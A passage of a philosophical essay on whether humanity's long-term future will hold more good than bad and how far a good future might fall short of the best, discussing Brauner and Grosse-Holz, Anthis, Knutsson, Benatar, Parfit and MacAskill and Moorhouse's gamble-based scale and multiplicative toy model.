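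It is less clear that the trend is upwards. Anthis cites the General Social Survey, in which Americans' reported happiness has hardly changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the country has become much richer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to put more effort into happiness itself once they have dealt with more basic problems. Future people might, for example, use genetic design to help those prone to misery.

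Animals make the estimate far more uncertain. For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most small animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after birth. If those brief lives are bad on balance, and if they matter much at all, they could outweigh everything that happens to people.

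Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space and takes animals along. When they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, the total was positive. When they used the square root of that number, it was negative. The square root gives small animals more weight relative to people, so an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth. Nobody knows whether either rule is right. The model also depends on several other guesses, and changing these can reverse the sign again.

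The animal numbers come from Brian Tomasik, a writer who has long warned that settling space could vastly multiply suffering. Settlers might stock other planets with wildlife to make them habitable, run detailed simulations of nature, or create digital minds to work for them. Even a small chance of this could matter a great deal. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will spread wildlife to ten million planets, the expected result is ten more Earths' worth of wild animals. But the same arithmetic applies to the chance that settlers will fill those planets with flourishing people, so small chances of vast outcomes favour pessimism only if the bad outcomes are more likely or more extreme than the good ones.

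### What powerful descendants would want

Because a spacefaring civilisation would probably be very unlike ours, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on an argument that doesn't extrapolate from present lives. Future people will have powerful tools for getting what they want, so the value of the future depends on how their wants compare with the values we would hold after ideal reflection. If we would then care about the freedom of a certain kind of being, for example, future people might care about it too, be indifferent to it, or want those beings to be unfree. Agreement and indifference both seem quite possible, but it would be a strange coincidence if future people valued exactly what we would consider bad.

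Brauner and Grosse-Holz infer that good futures would contain more net good than bad futures would contain net bad. People who shared our values would spend many of their resources on creating what we consider good. Indifferent people would spend most of theirs on things that don't matter to us, and would cause suffering only incidentally. They add that creating something deliberately tends to be far more efficient than creating it incidentally. With the same energy, a mind designed to be happy might produce much more happiness than a mind designed for work would produce suffering. Only about a fifth of a human body's energy goes to the brain, and only a small part of that goes to intense experience.

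This is a better argument than MacAskill's simpler version, because it explains why the size of good and bad results might follow people's intentions. Its weakness is that it assumes indifference does little damage. Conservationists don't object to wild animals being happy, but they may oppose any plan to change nature for the animals' sake. Factory farming also grew enormously while attitudes towards animals were arguably improving, so a forecaster in 1900 who knew only that sympathy for animals would spread would have been badly wrong about how animals would fare over the next century.

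Anthis lists factory farming as evidence on both sides. The suffering is unintended in the sense that nobody wants it for its own sake, which suggests that people mostly want good things. But people could end it and choose not to, so in another sense they do intend it. The second description seems more useful for forecasting, since the animals need someone to care enough to act. Beings who can protect themselves benefit from other people's indifference, or can at least bargain with them. Anthis therefore thinks much depends on whether future beings who can suffer will also have power. If most of them are small, strange minds created and controlled by others, cooperation among the powerful won't help them.

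Good may also be more complicated than bad. Many things have to go right for a life to contain friendship, knowledge, freedom and pleasure in the right combination, while pain can be terrible by itself. If so, most futures that fall short of an ideal would contain little of what we value but could still contain a lot of suffering. This is a serious problem for objective-list theorists, but not necessarily for hedonists, who think that pleasure is good by itself and have no obvious reason to think it more complicated than pain.

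Tomasik also doubts that anyone's values will control the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote his remark that humane values control little of what happens today, which he thinks makes it unlikely that such values will control much more in the distant future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that future people will probably have better ways of reaching compromises and carrying them out, which would help those who take part.

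### Survival compared with extinction

The title of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay is a claim about efforts to prevent extinction, which could be worthwhile even if the sign of the future were negative. They think, for instance, that if humanity survives, wiser descendants might discover that settling space would be bad and decide against it. Extinction would remove that option. But they think the option is worth fairly little, and illustrate why with invented numbers for the value of settlement:

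| | Indifferent people are in control | Good people are in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad matters far more than creating good | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is minus 3.75. If good people would recognise the case worth minus 10 and stay at home, its value becomes zero and the average rises to minus 1.25. The option removes only a small part of the danger, because the people who would do the most damage wouldn't use it. Anthis also objects that pessimists expect humanity to use its options badly, so telling them that humanity will use this one well begs the question. He adds that a civilisation spread across many stars would have no easy way to stop.

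Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a better reason for pessimists to favour survival is that someone else might settle space if we don't. Another species might evolve a civilisation on Earth, or aliens might arrive, and their values would probably be further from ours. Suppose human settlement would be worth minus 1, and that if humanity dies out, there is a probability *p* that others will settle the same region, with a value of minus *x*. Survival is then better only if *px* is greater than 1. If *p* is 20 percent, the others' civilisation would have to be more than five times as bad as ours. It might be, but the only technological civilisation we have seen is our own, which has already created factory farming. Others would also start millions of years later and might reach less of space, which makes a high *x* harder to defend. The possibility of other settlers should make a pessimist less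 opposed to survival, but it will rarely be enough to make her favour it.

Future people might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. That would give pessimists a reason to want humanity in space, if there is such suffering and if our descendants would end more of it than they caused.

The practical effects of working against extinction are easier to assess. Measures against pandemics or nuclear war often help countries cooperate, and they also prevent smaller disasters, which are far more likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of avoiding these smaller disasters is about half as large as the benefit of avoiding extinction, mainly because a shattered society might develop worse values. People can accept this whether they expect the future to be good or bad overall, because it concerns how good the future will be if extinction is avoided. Anthis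 would put more effort into improving the future directly, for example by widening moral concern and studying digital minds. He thinks that before humanity settles the universe, it must make sure that the future it would build "is one worth living in".

Anthis's inventory has six arguments that the future will hold more good than bad, six that it will hold more bad than good, and eleven that could support either view. He scored each argument for the strength of its evidence and combined the scores in several ways. About 30 percent of the totals were highly negative, 40 percent weakly negative, 30 percent weakly positive, and almost none highly positive. These percentages show how much his answer changes with the method of combining the same personal judgments, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. Many of the arguments also overlap, as he warns, so adding them up may count the same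 evidence twice. The inventory is more useful as a check for people who have considered only two or three of the arguments.

### Giving the bad more weight

Two people could agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about whether the overall expected value is positive or negative. Suppose the future has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10, a 30 percent chance of being worth nothing, and a 10 percent chance of being worth minus 50. Its expected value is 6 − 5, or 1. If bad things count double, it is 6 − 10, or minus 4. In this example, the expected value becomes negative once the bad has more than 1.2 times the weight of the good, so a small disagreement about how to weigh suffering can matter more than a large disagreement about history or technology.

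One reason for the extra weight is that many people think relieving someone's agony is morally more urgent than making a contented person happier by the same amount. Another reason concerns choice under risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that, even if longtermists are right about what is good and right that only consequences matter, we should use a decision theory that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction.

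The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a well-known theory of this type. We can calculate the expected value of the example by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting it. There is a 0.9 chance of ending up at least 50 above the worst outcome and a 0.6 chance of gaining another 10:

−50 + (0.9 × 50) + (0.6 × 10) = 1

A cautious person might square the two chances, which makes them smaller:

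−50 + (0.81 × 50) + (0.36 × 10) = −5.9

She agrees with her neighbour about how bad and how likely the bad futures are, but she would prefer a guaranteed outcome of zero value to risking them for the sake of the good ones. People disagree about whether such caution is reasonable when other people's lives are at stake. A person may be as careful as she likes with her own savings, but if she lets humanity die out, she also decides for everyone who might have had a wonderful life. If a theory recommends hastening extinction, many people will see that as a reason to reject the theory.

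Knutsson (2022) lowers the estimate in a different way, by adding to the list of bad things. He argues that certain acts and traits are bad in themselves, whatever their results, and either make the life of the being who has them worse or make the world worse. He discusses six kinds:

- harming others
- exposing others to a risk of harm
- allowing suffering in order to bring about supposed goods
- ignoring harm in order to bring about supposed goods
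- believing that good things elsewhere can outweigh extreme misery
- not being pained by the misery of others

Knutsson thinks these bad traits are common among humans and animals, and would be common among the people who set out to fill the galaxy with happy beings. Those people would have to run enormous risks on behalf of others, and would probably neglect some suffering they could have relieved. The world they created might also be worse than it looks. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson can reply that if there is misery anywhere in the universe, each robot either has a bad trait, because the misery doesn't trouble it, or is less blissful because it does.

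Callousness plausibly makes a person's life worse, at least on an objective-list theory that includes virtue. But then kindness, courage and loyalty should make a life better, and a civilisation of kind people might gain more from its virtues than it loses through its faults. Knutsson denies this. He thinks that living ideally doesn't make a life good, and that falling short of the ideal makes it worse. On that premise, the characters of additional beings can never raise the universe's total value and will nearly always lower it. Few optimists will accept the premise. His case for counting optimism itself as bad is also weak, because if misery can be outweighed, a person who believes so is right, and if it can't, the outlook is poor whatever anyone believes. Knutsson claims only that his considerations lower the expected value of the future, and doesn't try to show in this paper that it is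 negative.

### Ignorance about the sign

Perhaps nobody can estimate whether the good will outweigh the bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, distinguishes two versions of this view. Strong cluelessness is the view that we know nothing about how good or bad the world will be in thousands or millions of years, while weak cluelessness is the view that we know so little that we should adjust our decisions to account for our ignorance.

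The evidence is the poor record of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for twenty years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Demographers and climate scientists rarely look more than about a century ahead. The preprint also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on what people will discover, and nobody can predict a discovery in full without already having made it.

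The preprint argues that if we have no reason to think a good future more likely than a bad one, we should give each a probability of one half and treat the possible values as symmetrical around zero. The expected value of the long-run future then falls from roughly 10²⁸ good lives to zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people the catastrophe would have killed, but some global health charities would do more good for the same money.

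Strong cluelessness requires our evidence to be exactly balanced, which is hard to believe. If the chance of a good future were 51 percent and the chance of an equally bad one 49 percent, with 10²⁸ lives at stake either way, the expected value would be 2 percent of 10²⁸, or 2 × 10²⁶. Popper's argument doesn't establish an exact balance. Someone in 1500 could not have predicted anaesthetics, but she could reasonably have guessed that people would use new medical knowledge to reduce their own pain. The asymmetry of motives is a similarly general reason to expect more good than bad. It still counts as evidence even though it might fail if people redesigned their own minds, since their descendants might then have motives quite unlike ours.

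Being completely unsure whether the future will be good or bad makes its expected value zero only if the good and bad futures are equally extreme. If MacAskill is right that the worst possible world is worse than the best is good, we shouldn't assume that they are. An even chance of gaining 10 or losing 50, for example, has an expected value of minus 20, so ignorance might support pessimism. Someone could also refuse to assign any precise probability to a good future, and conclude that the expected value could be positive or negative, not that it is zero. Weak cluelessness is much easier to accept. It implies that estimates of astronomical value should be heavily discounted, but how heavily depends on judgments that the forecasting record can't supply.

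### Whether later good can make up for earlier suffering

All these estimates concern the future, but in the 2011 volumes of *On What Matters*, Parfit asked whether all of human history, including the past, will be worth it. On the total view, the answer depends on whether the past and future add up to a positive value. If the past is worth minus 500 and the future will be worth 1,000, history as a whole is worth 500, and the answer is yes.

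By 2017, Parfit had a more modest hope. In a line Anthis quotes, he wrote that the worlds some of our successors might make would not justify the suffering of the past, but could still give everyone, even "some of those who have suffered", a reason to welcome the universe's existence. The happiness of people in the year 3000 can't justify the enslavement of a woman who died in slavery in 1800, for example, and none of that happiness goes to her. But if she had known about it, she might have been glad that the world would go on and become so much better. Someone else who suffered as she did might have felt only bitterness, and Parfit allows for that by writing "some".

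The later claim is easier to defend because a person can have reasons to be glad of something that is bad on the whole. It is also weaker, because it doesn't imply that the good in history outweighs the bad. It therefore can't show that the future will hold more good than bad, or that creating the future would be justified if it required more suffering.

The philosopher David Benatar would reject both of Parfit's hopes. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argued that coming into existence is always a harm, because pain and pleasure differ when nobody is there to feel them:

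| | If a person exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

On Benatar's view, a person who never exists avoids pain, which is good, and misses pleasure, which is not bad because nobody is deprived of it. Existing therefore has a real disadvantage compared with never existing, and no real advantage. It would have been better never to begin even a life of a thousand happy years with a single headache. Benatar can accept that people who already exist have reasons to go on living and to enjoy what they have, but not easily that they have reason to be glad, all things considered, that there are people at all.

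Benatar's asymmetry explains some common judgments. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would be miserable, but don't think they must create one who would be happy. Few grieve for the happy people who might have lived on Mars. But these judgments may instead reflect that duties not to cause harm are stronger than duties to provide benefits. It is also hard to see why the absence of pain should be good even when nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad when nobody misses it. Someone who treats the two alike can say that both absences are neutral, or that the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is bad. In either case, a happy enough life can be better than none. The asymmetry would also give no reason against creating descendants who never suffered, though other people would have to live and suffer before such descendants could exist.

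A different objection is that one person's joy can't compensate for another's agony. People often accept pain for their own later benefit, as when they have an operation, but when the benefit goes to a stranger, the sufferer gets nothing. This point about compensation seems undeniable, and it is probably what Parfit meant by saying that the past would remain unjustified. But the joy may still make the world better overall. A parent who divides a cake unfairly may still make a party more enjoyable than it would have been without cake, even though the child who got none has not been compensated.

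Some people make the stronger claim that no amount of joy can outweigh extreme agony. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that MacAskill never asks in his book whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, although the answer affects nearly every priority. MacAskill does concede that the worst world would be more bad than the best world would be good, but this doesn't answer the objection, because it still allows enough good to outweigh the bad.

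One implication of the total view makes the stronger claim attractive. On the total view, a world with a thousand lives of torment at minus 100 is better than a world of a thousand blissful lives at 100, provided the first world also contains more than 20 million barely good lives at 0.01. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Counting the torment double only raises the number needed to 30 million. To avoid the conclusion entirely by giving torment more weight, one has to say that torment of that intensity can never be outweighed by slight pleasures, or perhaps by anything.

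If nothing can outweigh unbearable suffering, however, almost any future is bad on balance. Among billions of people, someone will almost certainly suffer unbearably next year, so even one more year of human life would be bad, however happy everyone else was. Knutsson quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who felt drawn to the view that nobody should have to be miserable so that others can be happy. Leslie thought a person would be "callous, morally stunted" to see no attraction in this view, but he urged his readers to reject it. One can agree with him and still hold that torment counts for far more than slight pleasures, in which case whether the future is good on balance depends on how much torment it contains. On that view, and on Benatar's, the most valuable part of Parfit's hope is that our successors will be able to prevent most suffering.

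## How far a good future could fall short of the best

Even if the future holds more good than bad, people may achieve only a small fraction of what they could have. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates this with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 10 percent of the best it could feasibly achieve. Removing every threat to survival would raise the expected value of the future by 2 percent of the best (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as it could feasibly be, if humanity survives, would raise it by 72 percent of the best (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much. On these numbers, people would lose most of the future's potential value even if humanity avoided the extinction that worried Parfit.

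In *No Easy Eutopia*, the Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make part of the case for the 10 percent figure. They argue that near-best futures are rare among those we might get if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. Whether people will try harder is a separate question.

### A scale based on gambles

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction without morally valuable successors has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. They value every other future by comparing it with a gamble between these two. If a guaranteed future would be exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, it is worth 0.3. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction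 would be better.

They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 0.9. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55. The scale ranks prospects by how good they are, not by whether people may choose them. Someone could think the coin toss is better and still believe it would be very wrong to gamble with everyone's lives.

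Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science is advancing safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Few people would exchange this world for a coin toss between something better and extinction, so intuitively it is worth more than half as much as the better outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this intuition makes their conclusion far from obvious.

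### Errors the inhabitants might not notice

Their case against the intuition begins with mistakes that could make this utopia lose most of its potential value without making anyone in it unhappy. One is staying small. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times as valuable as a single solar system, so on the total view a civilisation that stays in one solar system loses almost all its potential value. Its members would have no reason to complain, because a larger population wouldn't make them any better off.

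On other views, growth could be the mistake. Suppose people run vast numbers of digital minds, each for one afternoon's work. Each mind might be happy throughout, but it would have very little well-being compared with someone who lives a long life. On a critical-level view, each one could make the world worse.

Digital beings could greatly outnumber biological ones, so an error about them might outweigh everything else that people got right. The utopia as described contains little suffering among them, but their lives could still be far less good than possible. If people owned digital beings as they now own software, those beings might be content with lives only a fraction as good as they could have had. If death is bad in itself, shutting them down or heavily altering them might be a disaster on an enormous scale. Owning a being with moral standing may also be wrong even if it enjoys its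 work.

Giving digital beings full rights has risks too. If they could vote and their numbers grew faster than ours, they would soon be the majority and could control how society was run. Anyone who gives special importance to human values might then think almost everything worthwhile had been lost.

People could make either mistake out of indifference or false belief. The belief that digital beings are mere tools would be convenient for their owners, who might train AI advisers to support it. Even if some people knew better and cared, a majority could overrule them.

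Relying on the wrong theory of well-being is another source of error. Today the theories mostly agree about how to help people, since money, health and education tend to increase pleasure, satisfy preferences and provide the goods on objective lists. They would disagree much more about what kinds of minds to design. An objective-list theorist might think a galaxy of blissful but ignorant beings almost worthless. A hedonist might think a civilisation of scholars, artists and devoted friends just as wasteful, because the same energy could have supported far more bliss.

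Settlers would also have to divide up the stars. The first division might be permanent, because whoever reaches a solar system first may be able to hold it. If the rule were first come, first served, a few people willing and able to grab the most could end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive received an equal share, many shares would go to people who had no use for them or would use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space as a nature reserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider that a terrible waste.

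Moorhouse and MacAskill add many other possible errors, such as banning the most valuable experiences, filling the universe with identical lives, or caring less about later years just because they are later. The last of these could greatly reduce the future's value, even though it sounds minor. Someone who discounts each year by 2 percent would give up everything more than three centuries away to double the value of the coming year.

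They conclude that often no option is safe, in the sense of leading to a great outcome on most reasonable views. That seems right, but the items on the list can't all be mistakes at once. If hedonism is true, for example, a future without knowledge or friendship has lost nothing of value in itself. So the length of the list shows how many questions people might have to answer correctly, but not how likely they are to get any of them wrong.

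Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the world today is a moral catastrophe from many points of view, and they take this as evidence that people often get such questions wrong. They use "moral catastrophe" to mean an enormous loss of value, whereas Williams used it to mean wrongdoing. Opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans, who care equally about people in every country, object to millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Socialists object to extreme inequality, and religious believers are troubled that most people follow the wrong faith or none.

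This is good evidence that a society can lose a great deal of value without most of its members noticing, but weaker evidence that such a society would score below half on the gamble scale. A cosmopolitan who is appalled by the deaths of children would probably still refuse to swap the present world for a coin toss between an ideal one and extinction. If her refusal reflects how good she thinks each prospect is, she rates the present world above half despite those deaths.

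Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why a near-best future seems closer than it is. People often think one particular thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find that much is still missing. We might be making the same mistake about the common-sense utopia. But people who grow dissatisfied with good things may be undervaluing what they have, in which case their earlier judgment was more accurate.

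### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of separate goods than a sum. If it were a sum, a world that fully achieved four of five equally important goods and completely lacked the fifth would still score 80 percent. But if value is a product and variety is one of the factors, a world of happy, free clones might be worth very little, much as severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going well.

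One toy model treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one factor is so low. Since each factor is 0.5 on average, the mean value of a future with N factors is 0.5 to the power of N, or about 0.03 with five factors.

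To work out how often the product V exceeds some level x, start with two factors. If the first is u, the second has to be greater than x/u, which has a probability of 1 − x/u. Adding this up over every value of u from x to 1 gives

P(V > x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − x/u) du = 1 − x(1 + L), where L = −ln x

Each further factor adds another term to the bracket. With five factors,

P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24)

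By this formula, a quarter of futures are worth more than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the best feasible value in this model, so a mostly-great future has to reach half of that, or 0.24. At 0.24, L is about 1.43 and the bracket is about 4.10, so the probability of a mostly-great future is 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or about 1.5 percent. The median future is worth about 0.009, which is 2 percent of the best. If they had used the 99.99th percentile, as their definition does, the best would be 0.64 and about 0.6 percent of futures would reach half of it.

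The result depends heavily on the number of factors and on whether they are independent:

| Factors | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Futures that reach half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 5, always equal to one another | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |

In the last row, one underlying cause, such as the wisdom of whoever is in charge, determines all five factors. A mostly-great future is then almost nine times as likely as with five independent factors. The truth is probably in between, since a society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about population too. The number of factors depends on one's theory of value. A hedonist who accepts the total view might need only two, the number of beings and how happy each one is.

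The assumption that every value of a factor is equally likely matters even more. If each of the five factors always fell between 0.8 and 1, because people reliably did fairly well on every question, the mean value of a future would be about 0.59, and well over nine in ten futures would be at least half as good as the best. Multiplying the factors makes a future's value fragile only if very low scores are reasonably common. Showing that near-best futures are rare therefore requires separate evidence about how often people make disastrous errors.

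The model also leaves out every future that is worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. Letting the factors go below zero doesn't solve the problem. If one factor ran from −1 to 1, half of all futures would have negative value and the mean would be zero. If two factors could be negative, a world with terrible scores on both would count as good, since the product of two negatives is positive. Bad things seem to add to one another, which a product can't represent.

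In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with Moorhouse in April 2026, a reader named James objected that the whole series of essays assumes the future will be good on balance. He thought that if our descendants will be very different from us, we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

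Leaving them out is a reasonable way to limit an essay, but it makes the average future look better. MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of good things. Suppose a civilisation devotes nine-tenths of its resources to good things and one-tenth to equally intense bad ones. At four times the weight, its score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is just enough to count as mostly-great. At ten times, its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction.

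### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more systematically, without relying on the toy model, that nearly all plausible moral views are "fussy". A view is fussy if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say below 1 percent, assuming that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to achieve the best outcome. A view is "easygoing" if it implies that such futures are fairly likely under the same assumptions.

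On some views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources people use well. The total view is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. To come close to the best, people would have to settle most of those galaxies and use them in nearly the best way. If the best use of a star produces a thousand times as much value as an ordinary good use, a civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy with ordinary good lives achieves a thousandth of the best feasible value.

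The best uses may be much better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have a few extreme values far above the others, and they think experiences are similar. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

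The survey is weak evidence because it relies on people's memories and covers only human brains. A better reason to think a good future could fall far short of the best is that there are astronomically many ways to arrange matter, and it would be surprising if many of them came close to the best. This argument is strongest for people who could redesign minds. Parfit's optimistic thought about goods we cannot imagine supports the same conclusion, because the greater those goods are, the more a civilisation loses by never finding them.

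These views also imply that a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, which is a reason to think that value has an upper limit, so that further good things add less and less as a world approaches it.

If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, however, the view is in practice as fussy as one with no limit. The universe is enormous and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly. Each galaxy that humanity settles would therefore add about as much value as the one before, just as a billionaire's second extra dollar is worth almost exactly as much to her as her first.

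The limit might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Such a view still has to combine good and bad things, and the method matters, as a simple formula shows. Let one unit be the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star. The reachable universe contains about 10²² stars. Suppose that x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which is 0.5 for one unit and never exceeds 1, and that x units of bad are worth −x/(1 + x). We can apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and add the results, or subtract the bad from the good and apply the formula to what is left.

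| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² units of good, 1 of bad | Just under 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 10²² units of good, 9 of bad | 0.1 | Almost 1 |
| Equal, enormous amounts of good and bad | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 1 more unit of good | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

Counting good and bad things separately makes the view fussy about bad things. A civilisation could fill the reachable universe with flourishing people and still fail to be mostly-great because of one star's worth of misery. If bad things have no lower limit, or if the worst worlds are worse than the best worlds are good, even less misery would have the same effect. A civilisation of that size is unlikely to come so close to perfection by accident.

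The argument doesn't apply to joint counting, because a future with a good deal of misery can still come close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is probably the only easygoing kind of view, but they find it implausible for several reasons. One, shown in the last row of the table, is that on this view an enormous universe whose joys and horrors exactly cancel out is no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system makes it mostly-great.

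Every view that limits only humanity's contribution has another problem. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Under policy A, humanity adds 5 in either case, so the universe is worth 5 or 15. Under policy B, humanity adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the universe is worth 16 or 6. B is clearly better for the universe, because an equal chance of 6 or 16 is better than an equal chance of 5 or 15. But by the formula above, humanity's contribution scores about 0.83 under A and only 0.07 on average under B, so A is better on this view.

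Very bad futures are also a problem for this view. If value has no lower limit, or one far below zero, the worst future might score −10,000 when the best scores 1. A chance of slightly more than one in 10,000 of the worst would then outweigh a near-certainty of the best, and the view could easily imply that extinction is better. If there is a lower limit that a terrible world could approach, adding far more misery to such a world would hardly count. On this view, it might then be acceptable to take a gamble with equal chances of vastly more misery and of enough good to make up for the misery already there.

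These objections are serious, but so are the problems with the fussy views. A tipping point between joy and horror doesn't seem clearly worse than preferring a one in 100,000 chance of the best to a guaranteed utopia, or than letting one star's misery halve the value of 10²² stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that joint counting is only a "narrow slice" of the possible views. That is true of their classification, but dividing a view's rivals into more types doesn't make the view less probable. Many people would say that a free, happy and peaceful world is about as good as a world needs to be, and the difficulty of expressing this in a formula is only some evidence against it.

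The classification also covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects and that satisfy the other standard assumptions of expected utility theory. A footnote in the full version of the essays describes the first of these assumptions as very substantive. It excludes the view that a world of contemplative monks is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a world of adventurous explorers. The classification also leaves out Parfit's Lexical View, on which no amount of mediocre life can equal one blissful life. On that view, any chance of bliss, however small, is better than a guaranteed world of mediocre lives, so no number above zero is low enough to represent that world's value.

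### Uncertainty about the right view

Someone unsure whether a fussy view is correct might average across the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who gives equal credence to three of them. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view with no upper limit and 0.8 on each of the two views with one. The average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly-great.

But this average treats the difference between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is arbitrary. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this should have cut the unlimited view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, even when choosing between options whose size she already knew. That seems absurd. Moorhouse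 and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unlimited view more influence.

The method used to compare moral views can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a cautious option and a bold one. The cautious option has a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia and 5 percent chances each of eutopia and extinction. The bold option has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. A simple average across the views strongly favours the cautious option. A method that gives equal weight to each view's typical variation in value favours it slightly, and one that compares the views in pairs favours the bold option. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which option is better. Until people know how to compare the views, someone unsure which view is right can't be confident that the common-sense utopia is worth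 only a small fraction of the best future.

### What a low score means

A score on the gamble scale may reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs about value. Suppose a woman thinks the best future would be 100 times as good as the common-sense utopia because it would contain 100 times as many equally happy people. If she simply multiplies values by probabilities, she will give up the utopia for any chance of the best future above 1 percent, so the utopia scores 0.01. If she is cautious and squares the probability, as in the earlier example based on Buchak's theory, she will want a chance above 10 percent. The utopia then scores 0.1, although she hasn't changed her mind about how good either future is.

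Because their assumptions rule out this kind of caution, Moorhouse and MacAskill have to treat a refusal to gamble either as a judgment that the best future isn't much better than the utopia or as a moral objection to taking the risk. The assumptions don't guarantee their conclusion, since someone who accepts them can still hold an easygoing view. But they exclude one natural explanation of why people prefer the utopia, which is compatible with thinking that the utopia falls far short of the best.

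The score depends just as much on what is feasible. If astronomers discovered that humanity could reach twice as many galaxies as previously thought, the common-sense utopia's score would fall by about half on the total view, even though life in it would be the same. A low score can therefore mean either that the future is poor or only that the best feasible future is extremely good.

Moorhouse acknowledges in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the scale can make a good future sound barren. The joy, freedom and discoveries in a future that scores close to zero would still be real, and could dwarf everything humanity has achieved so far. Suppose the best feasible future is a million times as good as the common-sense utopia. The utopia then scores 0.000001, even if it is 1,000 times as good as the present world would be if it continued for equally long.

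Another reader in the thread, Rafael, asked why people should aim for the best future, which they will probably miss, when they could steadily improve on the present. He noted that the nearest good outcome might lie in the opposite direction from the best one. Moorhouse agreed that the plan most likely to produce a great future could be a bad plan, such as giving a few people enormous power and hoping they use it well. He added that even the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one to follow. He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving the likely ones will mostly require the same actions, such as preventing such concentrations of power.

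## Whether future people will aim at what is good

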